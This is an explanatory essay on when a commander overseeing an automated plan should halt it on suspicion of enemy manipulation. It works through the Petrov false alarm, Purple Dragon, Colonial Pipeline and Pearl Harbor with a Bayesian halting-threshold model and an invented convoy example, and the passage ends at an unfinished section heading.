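# When a commander should halt an automated plan on suspicion of enemy deception

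## The commander's problem

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre south of Moscow, told higher headquarters that the alarm was false. He was right, though he could not have proved it at the time. The case is a well-known example of a problem that arises wherever people supervise automatic procedures. A person who can interrupt a running procedure suspects, without proof, that something has gone wrong inside it, and the problem is harder when the suspected cause is an enemy.

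Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning before it went to the main early-warning command centre (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren, a red screen reading "launch", and a reliability level of "highest". As the system reported more launches, the wording changed to "missile strike". Under protocol, he was supposed to go by the computer readouts. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that any delay left the leadership with less time.

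Much of what Petrov knew suggested that the alert was false. His crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. A separate group of operators, whom protocol treated only as a support service, told him that they had registered no missiles either. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists further reasons from Petrov's own account: an attack out of the blue was unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and the system was new and its reliability was still in doubt. He also distrusted the alert because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that this was possible.

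Stanislav Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at fifty-fifty that night.

The cause was a fault, not enemy action. A commission of inquiry reportedly found that the software had processed the satellite's signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Forden and his co-authors infer that the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up near the equinox, and that high clouds over the field reflected sunlight into infrared sensors built to detect the glow of a rocket's exhaust. They call this a guess. The Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite watching the same fields from a second angle the next year, which fits their explanation.

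Petrov withheld only his confirmation of the alarm. He did not control any missiles, and the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain by itself, apparently as far as the General Staff. The BBC treats Soviet retaliation as almost certain if he had confirmed the alarm. Podvig disagrees, and his argument is more convincing because he sets out the procedure step by step. On a confirmed warning, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also names the preliminary command as the step that Petrov's decision may have prevented. Podvig concludes that the danger of the incident is "somewhat exaggerated", but concedes that almost no documents on such accidents survive and that historians depend on memoirs, interviews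 and semi-official histories.

### An adversary in place of the sunlight

The general problem keeps Petrov's position and changes the cause. A commander supervises a plan, which here means a sequence of actions that a machine or a fixed script carries out unless someone stops it. The commander can comply, which is to let the plan run, or halt, which is to stop it and accept the cost of stopping. A plan is manipulated when an adversary is using its inputs, its instructions or its predictability for the adversary's own ends. Otherwise it is sound. (A sound plan can still fail through bad luck or bad design. Soundness only means that no enemy is exploiting it.)

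Writers on military automation distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the machine takes it, from a human "on the loop", who oversees a machine that acts by itself. The commander here is on the loop, so doing nothing amounts to complying. But being in the loop does not guarantee better judgment. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts how American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war. The crews made the final decision to fire, and they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar.

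An adversary can attack a plan in three ways: false inputs, altered instructions, and luring. These leave different traces, and what a halt achieves depends on which one the adversary used.

A machine given false inputs works as its designers intended, but on a wrong picture of the world. This happened by accident in the Soviet Far East on 13 January 1978, when the commander of a radar site ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official and did not tell the headquarters above him. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the site generated an alarm that reached every higher command centre. The army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. An enemy able to insert such data could cause the same alarm on purpose.

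A false input shows up as a conflict with an independent view of the same facts. Inspecting the machine won't reveal it, because the machine is working correctly. A high confidence reading is little reassurance, since Horowitz and colleagues note that an attacker can feed a neural network data crafted to make it misidentify what it sees with high confidence. A halt works well here if it comes in time, because the harm lies in what the plan would do based on the false picture. But halting doesn't fix the corrupt source, so a commander who finds nothing wrong and restarts on the same inputs faces the same danger again.

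An enemy may instead alter the instructions, so that the orders are wrong even if the picture of the world is accurate. The example is again an accident rather than an enemy action. In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. One of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognised the order as an error and left their units as they were.

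In this case, the trace is in the instructions, and a commander finds it by comparing them with a copy that the adversary could not reach. For example, Soviet orders to use nuclear weapons carried codes, which units compared with codes that the General Staff had distributed beforehand. A halt stops the altered actions only if the command to halt travels by a path that the adversary does not control. Security researchers have shown that they can remotely break into a car's software and disable the brakes, which leaves the driver with the authority to stop but no means of doing so.

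Luring requires no tampering. The adversary learns in advance what the plan will do and arranges to be somewhere else when it happens, or to be waiting. *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), an internal history by the US National Security Agency, describes one such case. By the summer of 1966, more than a year of bombing in Vietnam had achieved less than American commanders expected. Ground sweeps of the areas that B-52 bombers had struck found lighter enemy losses than the bombing should have caused, and men and supplies still moved south. The intelligence about enemy positions may have been poor, or the enemy may have known when the bombers were coming. Either would have produced the same meagre results, and the commanders had no other evidence to tell them which was true.

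The investigation that followed, code-named Purple Dragon, found that poor security in planning and carrying out the strikes had been giving the enemy advance warning, according to the summary *Purple Dragon Study*. The clearest figures concern reconnaissance drones. Before every drone mission, the base at Bien Hoa radioed messages to the one at Da Nang. According to Station HYPO, a site on the history of codebreaking, the investigators predicted 18 of 24 missions from the pattern of traffic on that link alone. After the Americans secured the link, they recovered 70% of their drones, up from 35%.

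Warrior Maven's *NSA Spies Helped Save Drones From a Fiery Death Over Vietnam* quotes an NSA record of a much steeper drop in losses to enemy action, from two or three drones a week to one or two a year, once the launch aircraft also had secure radios. It also cites an official report that the Air Force lost more than 100 drones between 1970 and 1972. The NSA figure looks too good unless most of those losses were accidents or came before the new radios.

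Luring shows up in outcomes over many runs. A commander watching one run may see nothing wrong, because the inputs are true and the orders are genuine. A halt saves that mission, but the adversary keeps what it has learned, so tomorrow's mission is as exposed as today's if it follows the same habits. Changing how the missions were run helped the drones.

### The four outcomes, and some vocabulary

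The commander can comply or halt, and the plan can be sound or manipulated, which makes four possible outcomes. Complying with a sound plan is the ordinary case, in which the plan works as intended. Complying with a manipulated plan is a miss. Halting a manipulated plan prevents the harm but brings the disadvantages of stopping. Halting a sound plan is a needless halt, which brings the same disadvantages with no benefit. The two kinds of halt can be hard to tell apart even afterwards, because a halted plan does no harm whether or not an enemy was exploiting it. Petrov was unusual in learning within half an hour whether he had been right.

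Which error is worse depends on what the decision-maker has to lose. Horowitz and his co-authors report that American officials worry most about a warning system that shows an attack when none is coming, while Chinese officials, who doubt that their forces would survive a surprise strike, worry more about a system that misses a real attack.

In the commander's problem, a false alarm is a warning of manipulation when the plan is sound, and it is a reason to halt. The siren in Petrov's bunker was a false alarm in the everyday sense, since it warned of missiles that did not exist, but it was a reason to go ahead. A false alarm is also different from a needless halt, because a commander can ignore the warning or can halt a sound plan without one.

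The prior is the probability of manipulation before the commander considers the evidence at hand. It comes from general knowledge of how often enemies attempt manipulation, how easy it would be, and how tense the times are. Petrov's belief that a surprise attack was unlikely was a prior about missiles. His later fifty-fifty estimate was not a prior, because he already had evidence from the screen, the sensor picture and the other operators' reports.

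The likelihood ratio measures how far evidence moves the commander from the prior. It is the probability of the evidence if the plan is manipulated, divided by its probability if the plan is sound. A ratio well above 1 points towards manipulation, a ratio below 1 points away from it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged. The same reasoning applies to Petrov's judgement of whether an attack was real. His crew's clean equipment check was almost no help, because healthy equipment passes inspection whether it is detecting missiles or sunlight reflected off a cloud. The sensor picture was more useful, because a real launch should have shown up on it.

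A commander can often take a middle course between complying and halting by holding, which means pausing briefly to gather evidence, with the option to resume. Petrov held when he checked the equipment and the picture. He also told the BBC that he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds, unable to move. This was hesitation, a delay that gathers no useful evidence and has its own causes.

A hold is useful only before the point of no return, after which halting no longer prevents the harm. Soviet leaders had little time in 1983. Forden and colleagues write that ground radars might give them as much as 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Petrov became certain after 23 minutes, when most of that time would have passed. The Soviet procedure partly allowed for this by putting the irrevocable step late, so the leadership could issue the preliminary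 command and still decide not to fire.

At some probability of manipulation, halting becomes the better bet. That probability is the halting threshold, and where it lies depends on the costs.

### The convoy example

A simple invented case makes these quantities easier to reason about. A system sends each supply convoy out at a set hour along a set road unless the commander intervenes. An enemy could exploit the convoys in any of the three ways. It could plant a report that a mined road is clear, or slip a new destination into the dispatch orders. It could also watch the road for a few weeks, learn the timetable and lay an ambush, which the fixed schedule makes the easiest option.

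The losses are in arbitrary units, and only their proportions matter.

| | Plan sound | Plan manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 (the convoy arrives) | 100 (a miss) |
| Halt | 10 (a needless halt) | 10 (the harm averted) |

Any halt causes a loss of 10, because the supplies arrive late whatever the reason for stopping them. Real halts vary, but a single figure keeps the example readable. Before looking at anything specific to tonight's convoy, the commander thinks that two in a hundred plans like this one are manipulated, so the prior is 2%.

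The commander also has a detector, a routine that compares reports, orders and recent enemy movements and raises a flag when they look wrong. It flags 90% of manipulated plans and 5% of sound ones, and the flags on sound plans are false alarms. The detector does not halt plans itself, so a manipulated plan that it fails to flag becomes a miss only if the commander complies.

All these numbers are invented and are not estimates of real ambush rates or detector performance. Suppose the detector flags tonight's convoy. The trucks will leave on schedule unless the commander stops them.

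## How sure a commander must be before halting

The detector also flags one sound plan in twenty, so its flag on tonight's convoy does not prove there is an ambush. The commander needs to know how probable manipulation now is, and how probable it must be to justify delaying the trucks. The second probability depends only on the losses from wrongly stopping or wrongly continuing, so a commander can work it out before the detector flags a plan.

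### The halting threshold

Let p be the probability that the plan is manipulated. H is the loss from halting a sound plan, D is the loss from following a manipulated plan, and R is the loss from halting a manipulated plan. R is rarely zero, because the supplies are late either way. Following a sound plan causes no loss.

A commander who complies loses D with probability p, so the expected loss (the average over many decisions like this one) is pD. A commander who halts loses H if the plan is sound and R if it is manipulated, so the expected loss is (1 − p)H + pR. Halting is the better choice when

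pD > (1 − p)H + pR.

Gathering the terms in p on one side gives p(H + D − R) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + D − R).

The right-hand side is the halting threshold. It depends on how much a halt wastes if the plan is sound and how much it saves if the plan is manipulated, which is D − R. Past the point of no return, a halt saves nothing, so D − R is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no amount of suspicion justifies a halt.

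For the convoy, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 100 − 10), or 10%. A needless halt wastes 10 and a justified one saves 90, so the commander breaks even at nine needless halts for every ambush avoided. The threshold depends on the cargo. It would be 1% if the trucks carried spare uniforms and the loss from any delay were only 1, and 40% if that loss were 40.

### What the flag is worth

Before the flag, the probability of manipulation was 2%, well under the 10% threshold for halting, so the commander was right to let convoys run. In odds, 2% is 1 to 49 and 10% is 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so to justify a halt the commander needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 49/9, or about 5.4.

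The detector flags 90% of manipulated plans and 5% of sound ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. It raises the odds to 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%. Complying now has an expected loss of about 27 and halting has a loss of 10, so the commander should halt. (The multiplication holds only if the enemy has not shaped the evidence and the commander has not already counted it in another form.)

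If 20 of 1,000 convoys are manipulated, the detector flags 18 of them and 49 of the 980 sound ones. A commander who halts on every flag therefore stops 67 convoys, 49 of them (about 73%) needlessly.

| Policy over 1,000 convoys | Needless halts | Misses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Halt on a flag | 49 | 2 | 870 |
| Always halt | 980 | 0 | 10,000 |

Waiting for proof before halting is also a choice of threshold. A commander might prefer it because being wrong in nearly three halts out of four looks like poor judgement. But if proof means 95% certainty, the formula gives that threshold only when a needless halt wastes 19 times as much as a justified halt saves. For the convoy, a needless halt would have to waste 1,710 instead of 10.

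Some decisions do call for near certainty because acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act. Criminal courts require it because most people think it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A late convoy is much less serious than a wrongful conviction. Getting from a 2% prior to 95% would also take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 931, which this detector can never supply. A commander who insisted on 95% would comply with every flagged plan and lose 2,000 per thousand convoys instead of 870. Petrov also lacked proof when he reported the missile warning as a false alarm.

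At this threshold, most of the halted convoys will turn out to have been safe, so a superior should judge the commander's record by the total loss over many convoys rather than by each halt on its own.

### The same rule for people and machines

The formula applies signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1940s and early 1950s. A radar operator has to decide whether a faint trace on the screen is an aircraft or noise, and can mistake either one for the other. Psychologists soon applied the theory to human perception.

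Signal detection theory distinguishes a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it tells signals from noise, from its criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before it reports a signal. Lowering the criterion catches more signals but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better sensitivity reduces both misses and false alarms at once. A commander can therefore reduce needless halts immediately by ignoring weaker warnings, but will miss more real deceptions.

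The best criterion is a likelihood ratio equal to the prior odds that the plan is sound, multiplied by H / (D − R). For the convoy, that is 49 × 10/90, or about 5.4, the same figure as before. The criterion gets stricter as manipulation gets rarer, so a warning that justifies halting in a war zone may not justify it in a quiet port.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method requires each candidate's probability of a miss and of a false alarm. It also requires the prior probability of failure and the benefit or harm of each right or wrong decision, which are the same for both candidates. The better candidate is the one with the higher expected value.

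Suppose an experienced officer, in place of the detector, reads the convoy reports. She is slow to suspect anything, so she misses 30% of manipulated plans but wrongly suspects only 1% of sound ones. These figures are invented too. If the commander halts whenever she is suspicious, the expected loss over 1,000 convoys is 838, slightly lower than the detector's 870. If the prior were 4% instead of 2%, her loss would be 1,576 and the detector's 1,240. The two losses are equal at a prior of about 2.2%.

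So neither people nor machines are the better detector in general, and those who disagree about which to trust may really disagree about how often the enemy attacks. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare modes of automation, such as a machine that only warns and one that halts the plan itself. Their paper is about failures, though, and an enemy complicates the comparison because, unlike a worn bearing, he can study the detector and may learn to get past it more than 10% of the time.

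### When nobody knows the prior

Commanders seldom have a firm figure for the prior probability of manipulation. They can't simply count past cases, because a successful manipulation may look like bad luck or poor intelligence, as American commanders in Vietnam found.

The commander doesn't always need an exact prior. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 reaches the threshold for halting if the prior odds of deception are at least 1 to 162, a prior of about 0.6%. Below that, the commander should comply even after a flag. The absence of a flag is evidence that the plan is sound, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, but even an unflagged convoy should stay in its depot if the prior is above about 51%. Between 0.6% and 51%, the best policy is to halt when the detector raises a flag and comply when it does not.

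A commander who thinks the prior is between 1% and 10% therefore doesn't need a more exact estimate. The difficult cases are quiet sectors, where the prior might be 0.3% or 1%. Learning from experience which is right would take many hundreds of convoys, and the enemy's habits could change in the meantime.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, dealt with the same difficulty in American nuclear warning. Sensors such as radars and satellites can miss an attack or report one that isn't happening, so decision-makers have to read their signals as probabilities. Those probabilities are themselves "fuzzy" because there is little evidence from which to estimate them. In their method, the decision-maker starts by listing several hypotheses about the general situation, each with its own probability of attack. When a signal arrives, the decision-maker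 updates the probability of each hypothesis, then the probability of attack under each one.

In the convoy example, suppose that the commander's 2% is an average of two possibilities. The enemy has an 80% chance of ignoring the road, in which case 0.5% of plans are manipulated, and a 20% chance of hunting convoys, in which case 8% are. In the first stage, tonight's flag raises the probability that the enemy is hunting from 20% to about 35%, because flags are more common when it is (11.8% of convoys get one, against 5.4% otherwise). In the second stage, the flag raises the probability that tonight's plan is manipulated to 61% if the enemy is hunting and to about 8% if it is not.

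| | Enemy ignoring the road | Enemy hunting convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the flag | 80% | 20% |
| Probability after the flag | 65% | 35% |
| Chance that a plan is manipulated, before the flag | 0.5% | 8% |
| Chance that tonight's plan is manipulated, after the flag | 8% | 61% |

The average of the two results, weighted 65% and 35%, is again 27%, so the extra work makes no difference tonight. A commander who minimises expected loss needs only that average, however uncertain the figures behind it are.

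The flag has made it more likely that the enemy is hunting, which raises the risk for every later convoy. Tomorrow's prior is now about 3.1% instead of 2%. Separating the two stages also shows that it would be most useful to learn whether the enemy is hunting. If the commander learned for certain that the enemy was ignoring the road, the probability for tonight would fall to 8%, below the threshold, and the trucks could leave. Whether to wait for such information is a separate decision, which Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) later modelled for an intelligence analyst who can warn a superior at once or wait until more is known.

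A commander could also decide without a prior by using minimax regret, a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, which requires only the table of losses. The regret of a choice is its loss minus the loss of the best choice in the same circumstances. Complying with a manipulated plan loses 100 and halting it loses 10, so complying has a regret of 90. Halting a sound plan loses 10 and complying with it loses nothing, so halting has a regret of 10. The other two outcomes have no regret. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is to halt.

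The rule uses neither the prior nor the flag, so the commander halts every convoy every night, flagged or not, even on a road where nobody has seen the enemy for a year. Over 1,000 convoys the total loss is 10,000, five times the loss from ignoring the threat. With two options, the rule compares H directly with D − R, so a plan would never run if a justified halt saved more than a needless one wasted. This in effect treats manipulation as a fifty-fifty chance, which a commander who thinks manipulation is rare has no reason to accept.

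Minimax regret is less crude if the commander applies it to a standing policy, chosen before the detector runs. Halting only on a flag then has an expected regret of 0.5 if the plan is sound and 9 if it is manipulated, so its worst case is slightly better than the 10 from always halting. But that advantage depends on a good detector. If it missed 12% of manipulated plans instead of 10%, the worst case would be 10.8, and always halting would again be the better of the two policies under this rule. Minimax regret may suit a single decision about which the commander knows nothing, but for a convoy that leaves every night, using even a rough prior is much better.

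### Catastrophic losses

The formula also seems to lead to paralysis when a miss would be catastrophic, because the threshold shrinks towards zero as D grows. If the harm from a miss were 1,000,000 and the harm from a halt were still 10, the threshold would be 0.001%, and the 2% prior alone would justify halting. Someone could therefore argue that any suspicion is sufficient when the stakes are high enough.

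The argument works only if halting causes little loss, which is often not true in high-stakes cases. If the convoy is carrying ammunition to a besieged garrison that will fall tonight without it, at a further loss of 400, an ambush would now lose 500 and a halt would lose 410 whether or not there is an ambush. Although the loss from a missed ambush is five times what it was, the threshold for halting has risen from 10% to 82%, because a halt still saves only 90 if there is an ambush and now wastes 410 if the road is clear. After a flag that puts the probability of an ambush at 27%, the commander should therefore send the trucks.

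A halt often has only a small chance of causing a disaster, but that chance is enough to answer the argument. Suppose a miss means a loss of 1,000,000 and any halt has a one in a thousand chance of causing an equally bad disaster. The expected loss from halting is then about 1,010, and the threshold is about 0.1%, a hundred times higher than before. Making both disasters larger doesn't bring the threshold back down, because the expected losses from halting and from continuing grow together. When the two disasters are equally bad and very large, the commander's suspicion must exceed roughly the probability that halting causes one to justify a halt.

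Nuclear warning is the extreme case because failing to respond to a real attack and retaliating against an imaginary one would both be catastrophic. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies for responding to a reported missile attack, including waiting until the missiles land. In their analysis, the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning system is, as the threshold would suggest. The thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* found accidental war "not very probable" if the United States launched only under attack, but significantly more likely if it launched on warning. A government that considered only the loss from a missed attack would accept launch on warning despite this greater risk.

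The argument from catastrophe still holds when halting is safe and causes little disruption. If a halt would delay the plan by only a few minutes and no one depends on it during that time, a small suspicion is enough to justify halting.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

A control-room supervisor at Colonial Pipeline had to make this kind of decision early on 7 May 2021. The company's pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States. Just before 5:00 a.m., an employee found a ransom note on the company's business network, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), by Colonial's chief executive. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted the company's systems. The employee told the supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

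The plan in this case was to run the pipeline normally through a separate control network. The plan was manipulated if the intruders had reached that network or would reach it while the pipeline kept running. Blount says the company did not know where the attack had begun or how far it had spread.

The ransom note proved that someone had broken into the business network. It was much weaker evidence of a break-in to the control network, because extortionists who had reached only the business network would have left the same note. Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant, in his *Prepared Statement* (2021), told Congress that there have been fewer publicly disclosed intrusions into control networks than into business networks, but that their impact can be far greater. In the formula, that meant a low prior, which weakened the case for halting, and a high D, which strengthened it.

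Waiting for proof would have taken too long. Carmakal's team later traced the earliest sign of the break-in to 29 April, eight days before the note appeared, but nobody at the control centre could have known that at dawn on 7 May. In *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a published hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Senator James Lankford asked whether the intruders could have changed the pipeline's pressure or flow. Blount replied that the company probably did not know the answer for days.

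The halt was disruptive. The whole system had never stopped before, except for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000, and the lines did not begin returning to service until the evening of Wednesday 12 May. Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. Blount described people fighting in queues and filling garbage bags with gasoline, and said his concern on the first day was for ambulances and other emergency services. Colonial also paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of them. It is debatable how much of the ransom to attribute to the halt, since DarkSide would have demanded it anyway, but Blount said he paid to restart the pipeline sooner.

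Blount told Hawley that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised control system made the shutdown worthwhile. He said this a month after the shutdown, and the supervisor had not made that estimate at the time. But his statement implies a threshold of 1%, which by the formula is right only if a justified shutdown saves 99 times as much as a needless one wastes. The outage lasted about five and a half days. If harm grows in proportion to time, an attack through the control network would have had to stop the pipeline for about a year and a half to be 99 times as bad.

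That is hard to believe, though the comparison is rough. A long outage does more harm per day than a short one, because reserves run out, and a ruptured pipeline could kill people. But the supervisor could reasonably have used a probability closer to 10% than Blount's figure, given a ransom note on the business network and no idea how far the intruders had gone. At 10%, the shutdown was justified if the attack would have been at least nine times as bad, which is equivalent to about seven weeks without the pipeline. Serious damage to pumps and valves could plausibly cause that.

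The decision to halt may also have caused less than five and a half days of lost fuel. H should include only the losses that the halt added. Blount said that the company had to restore critical systems on its business network before it could run the pipeline safely again. If so, the attack might have forced a stoppage within days even if the supervisor had let the pipeline run. That would lower H and make the halt easier to justify.

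Within days, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said they had no indication that the intruders had reached the controls, according to Nextgov's *Federal Agencies Say 'No Evidence' Hackers Affected Colonial's Operational Technology* (2021), and Mandiant had found none by the Senate hearing in June. Blount says the response stopped the malware from spreading. That may be true, but investigators would also have found no evidence if the intruders had never tried to go further. The halt was probably needless but still probably the right decision, since nine in ten halts made at a 10% probability of compromise would be needless.

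The company's general rule is harder to defend than the supervisor's decision. Anyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to the field operators, can stop work if they believe safety is at risk. Blount told the senators that staff train to respond to any threat, down to an extension cord that someone might trip over. Stopping work to tape down a cord takes a minute, so a very small risk justifies it. Stopping the pipeline cut off nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, so justifying that requires much stronger suspicion.

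## Judging evidence the adversary may have shaped

When an adversary can choose some of the evidence, its likelihood ratio has to account for what the adversary would choose to show. A report that tonight's road is clear is weak evidence if an enemy lying in ambush would have sent the same report. Bayes' rule still applies, but the commander needs to know how a report reached headquarters before estimating its likelihood ratio.

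### Two alarms from one sensor

Suppose a second detector also raises an alarm about tonight's convoy. If the two detectors were independent, each alarm would multiply the odds of manipulation by 18. Together they would multiply the prior odds of 1 to 49 by 324, raising the probability of manipulation from 2% to 87%.

But suppose both detectors process data from the same roadside sensor in the same way. Anything that sets off the first will also set off the second, whether or not there is an ambush, so the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of an ambush stays at 27%.

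This mistake does no harm at the convoy's usual threshold of 10%, because the commander should halt at either figure. It would matter for the ammunition convoy to the besieged garrison, where the threshold was 82%. A commander who believed 87% would stop those trucks. At the correct figure of 27%, sending them has an expected loss of about 134, compared with 410 for stopping them.

Often the commander won't know whether two detectors share a source. Even a 10% chance that they do lowers the 87% to 70%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 40%. The effect is this large because two independent detectors would both raise a false alarm on only one sound plan in 400, while two that share a source would do so on one in 20.

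Petrov faced a version of this problem in 1983. If Forden and his co-authors are right about the cause, the same sunlit clouds produced all five launch reports, so the last four added very little evidence. The operators who told Petrov they had registered no missiles were a more useful source, because sunlight on a cloud in Montana could not have affected them in the same way. A commander can ask of any two reports whether one fault, or one act by the enemy, could have produced both.

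### An all-clear the enemy may have sent

Now suppose that, after the first alarm, a scout post farther up the road gives the all-clear. The post is independent of the detector and just as accurate. It gives the all-clear for 95% of sound plans and 10% of manipulated ones, so its all-clear has a likelihood ratio of 10/95, or about 0.1. This lowers the probability of manipulation from 27% to about 4%, which is low enough for the trucks to leave.

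That calculation assumes that the enemy can't control the scout post's radio. Suppose instead that an enemy who is manipulating the plan would control the radio half the time, and would always use it to send an all-clear. The probability of an all-clear from a manipulated plan is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, and the likelihood ratio rises to 55/95, or about 0.58. The all-clear lowers the probability of manipulation only from 27% to about 18%, so the commander should still halt.

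| Chance that a manipulating enemy controls the radio | Probability of manipulation after the alarm and the all-clear |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 21% | 10% (the threshold) |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 28% |

The all-clear stops being useful for tonight's decision once the chance of capture passes about 21%, well before capture becomes likely. In the last row, an all-clear slightly raises suspicion, because a scout post on a safe road sometimes reports trouble by mistake and a captured one never does.

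An alarm over the same doubtful radio would keep much more of its value. An enemy who wants the convoy to leave would not send one, so an alarm can come only from a post he doesn't control. If there is a 50% chance that the post has been captured, the alarm's likelihood ratio is 9 instead of 18, which would still raise the probability from 27% to 77%. An enemy who wants the convoy to stay would instead send false alarms. So a commander who distrusts a channel should mainly discount the reports that the enemy would want believed.

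Several doubtful channels can together justify continuing a plan if the enemy has to capture each one separately. All-clears from three such posts would lower the probability to about 7%. If all three report through one relay station, the enemy can capture them all by capturing the relay, and the probability stays at 18%.

### A warning model with unreliable sources

Evidence usually arrives over days, and a source that looked sound at first may later look doubtful. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst's decision about whether to issue a warning in this situation.

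The analyst begins with what will stay fixed during the crisis, mainly the adversary's intentions and capabilities, and gives each combination a probability. She then lists the states the crisis can pass through, such as the positions of an enemy fleet, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one period. These probabilities depend on the adversary's intentions. Some states are end points, such as the fleet's arrival within range of its target. The analyst observes only signals that depend on the current state, not the state itself, so the model is a hidden Markov model.

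For each signal she also allows for the credibility of its source. If S is the signal, X the state of the crisis and R the credibility of the source, the model uses

Prob(S given X) = the sum over R of Prob(R) × Prob(S given R and X).

The 55% for the scout post came from a sum of this kind, with one term for a captured radio and one for an uncaptured radio. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's version, Prob(R) is the same whatever the adversary is doing. That assumption suits a broken receiver better than a captured one. An enemy captures a channel in order to use it, so for a captured channel Prob(R) has to depend on X.

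The analyst treats sources that depend on one another as a single source in the model, so that she doesn't count the same alarm twice. Each new signal also changes her estimate of its source's credibility, and she then has to use the new estimate to recalculate everything from that source's first report onward.

In the last step, the analyst decides whether to issue an alert now. For each type of alert and each time she could issue it, she adds the loss the alert itself would cause to the expected loss from an attack that comes before the response is ready. Each response needs a minimum lead time, and an alert that leaves less time than that is too late. If alerting now gives the lowest total, she issues that alert. Otherwise she waits for the next signal and recalculates.

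Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the attack will come eventually, so "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". A convoy commander can't assume this, since most convoys are in no danger on any given night.

### Radio silence before Pearl Harbor

One test of the model covered the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The hidden state was the position of the Japanese aircraft carriers. A cable of 26 November placed them in home waters, near the port of Sasebo, and American naval intelligence took this as certain. From the next morning until the attack, nobody intercepted a radio signal they could attribute to the carriers.

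On 1 December, the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded from the silence that the carriers were still in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated how likely silence was in each area, relying partly on what American officers had written that year.

| Position of the carriers | Probability of radio silence |
|---|---|
| Home waters | 0.8 |
| Open Pacific, out of range of any target | 0.8 |
| Near Oahu, the Philippines or another target | 0.5 |
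| Near China or the Japanese-held Mandate islands | 0.2 |

On these figures, silence was equally probable whether the carriers were in port or on the open ocean, so it was no reason to believe they were in port. It was evidence against some other positions. Each silent half-day multiplied the odds that the carriers were on the open ocean rather than near the Philippines by 1.6. (This ignores a chance of about 3% that both American listening stations were out of action, in which case silence meant nothing.) As the days passed, an early strike on Manila Bay became less probable, and it became more probable that the carriers were waiting at home before a later attack there or were already on their way to Oahu.

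Analysts should therefore have concluded from the silence that they had lost track of the carriers. At the 27 knots the model assumes, ships that had left port could move 324 nautical miles farther away every twelve hours. The Americans also had reason to expect an attacker to keep silent. In March 1941, Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger wrote that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters without any warning from intelligence. Martin added in August that such a force would make every effort to avoid detection.

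The model issued its alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, but the probabilities behind it were tiny. Even on 5 December, the model gave only about a half-percent probability of an attack on Oahu within four days, and on 6 December about 2.5% within seven. The alert came so early because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a successful attack, which gives a halting threshold of 0.001%. If the loss from sending the fleet to sea had been a hundredth of the loss from a successful attack, the threshold would have been 1%, and the 5 December estimate would not have justified sending it.

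They acknowledge that they found no record of how American leaders weighed these losses, and that they chose figures from their own sense of history. They also report that the alert depends heavily on those figures, so the case is better evidence about how to interpret silence than about whether the model would have saved the fleet.

After two pieces of news in late November, a diplomatic breakdown and a report of Japanese task forces forming, the model gave Manila Bay an 85.5% chance of being the target and Oahu 9.5%. Manila Bay still ranked above Oahu after ten days of silence. A commander can update correctly on the evidence without discovering that the starting belief was wrong, and a deceiver can exploit this.

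### Deception that fits what the target believes

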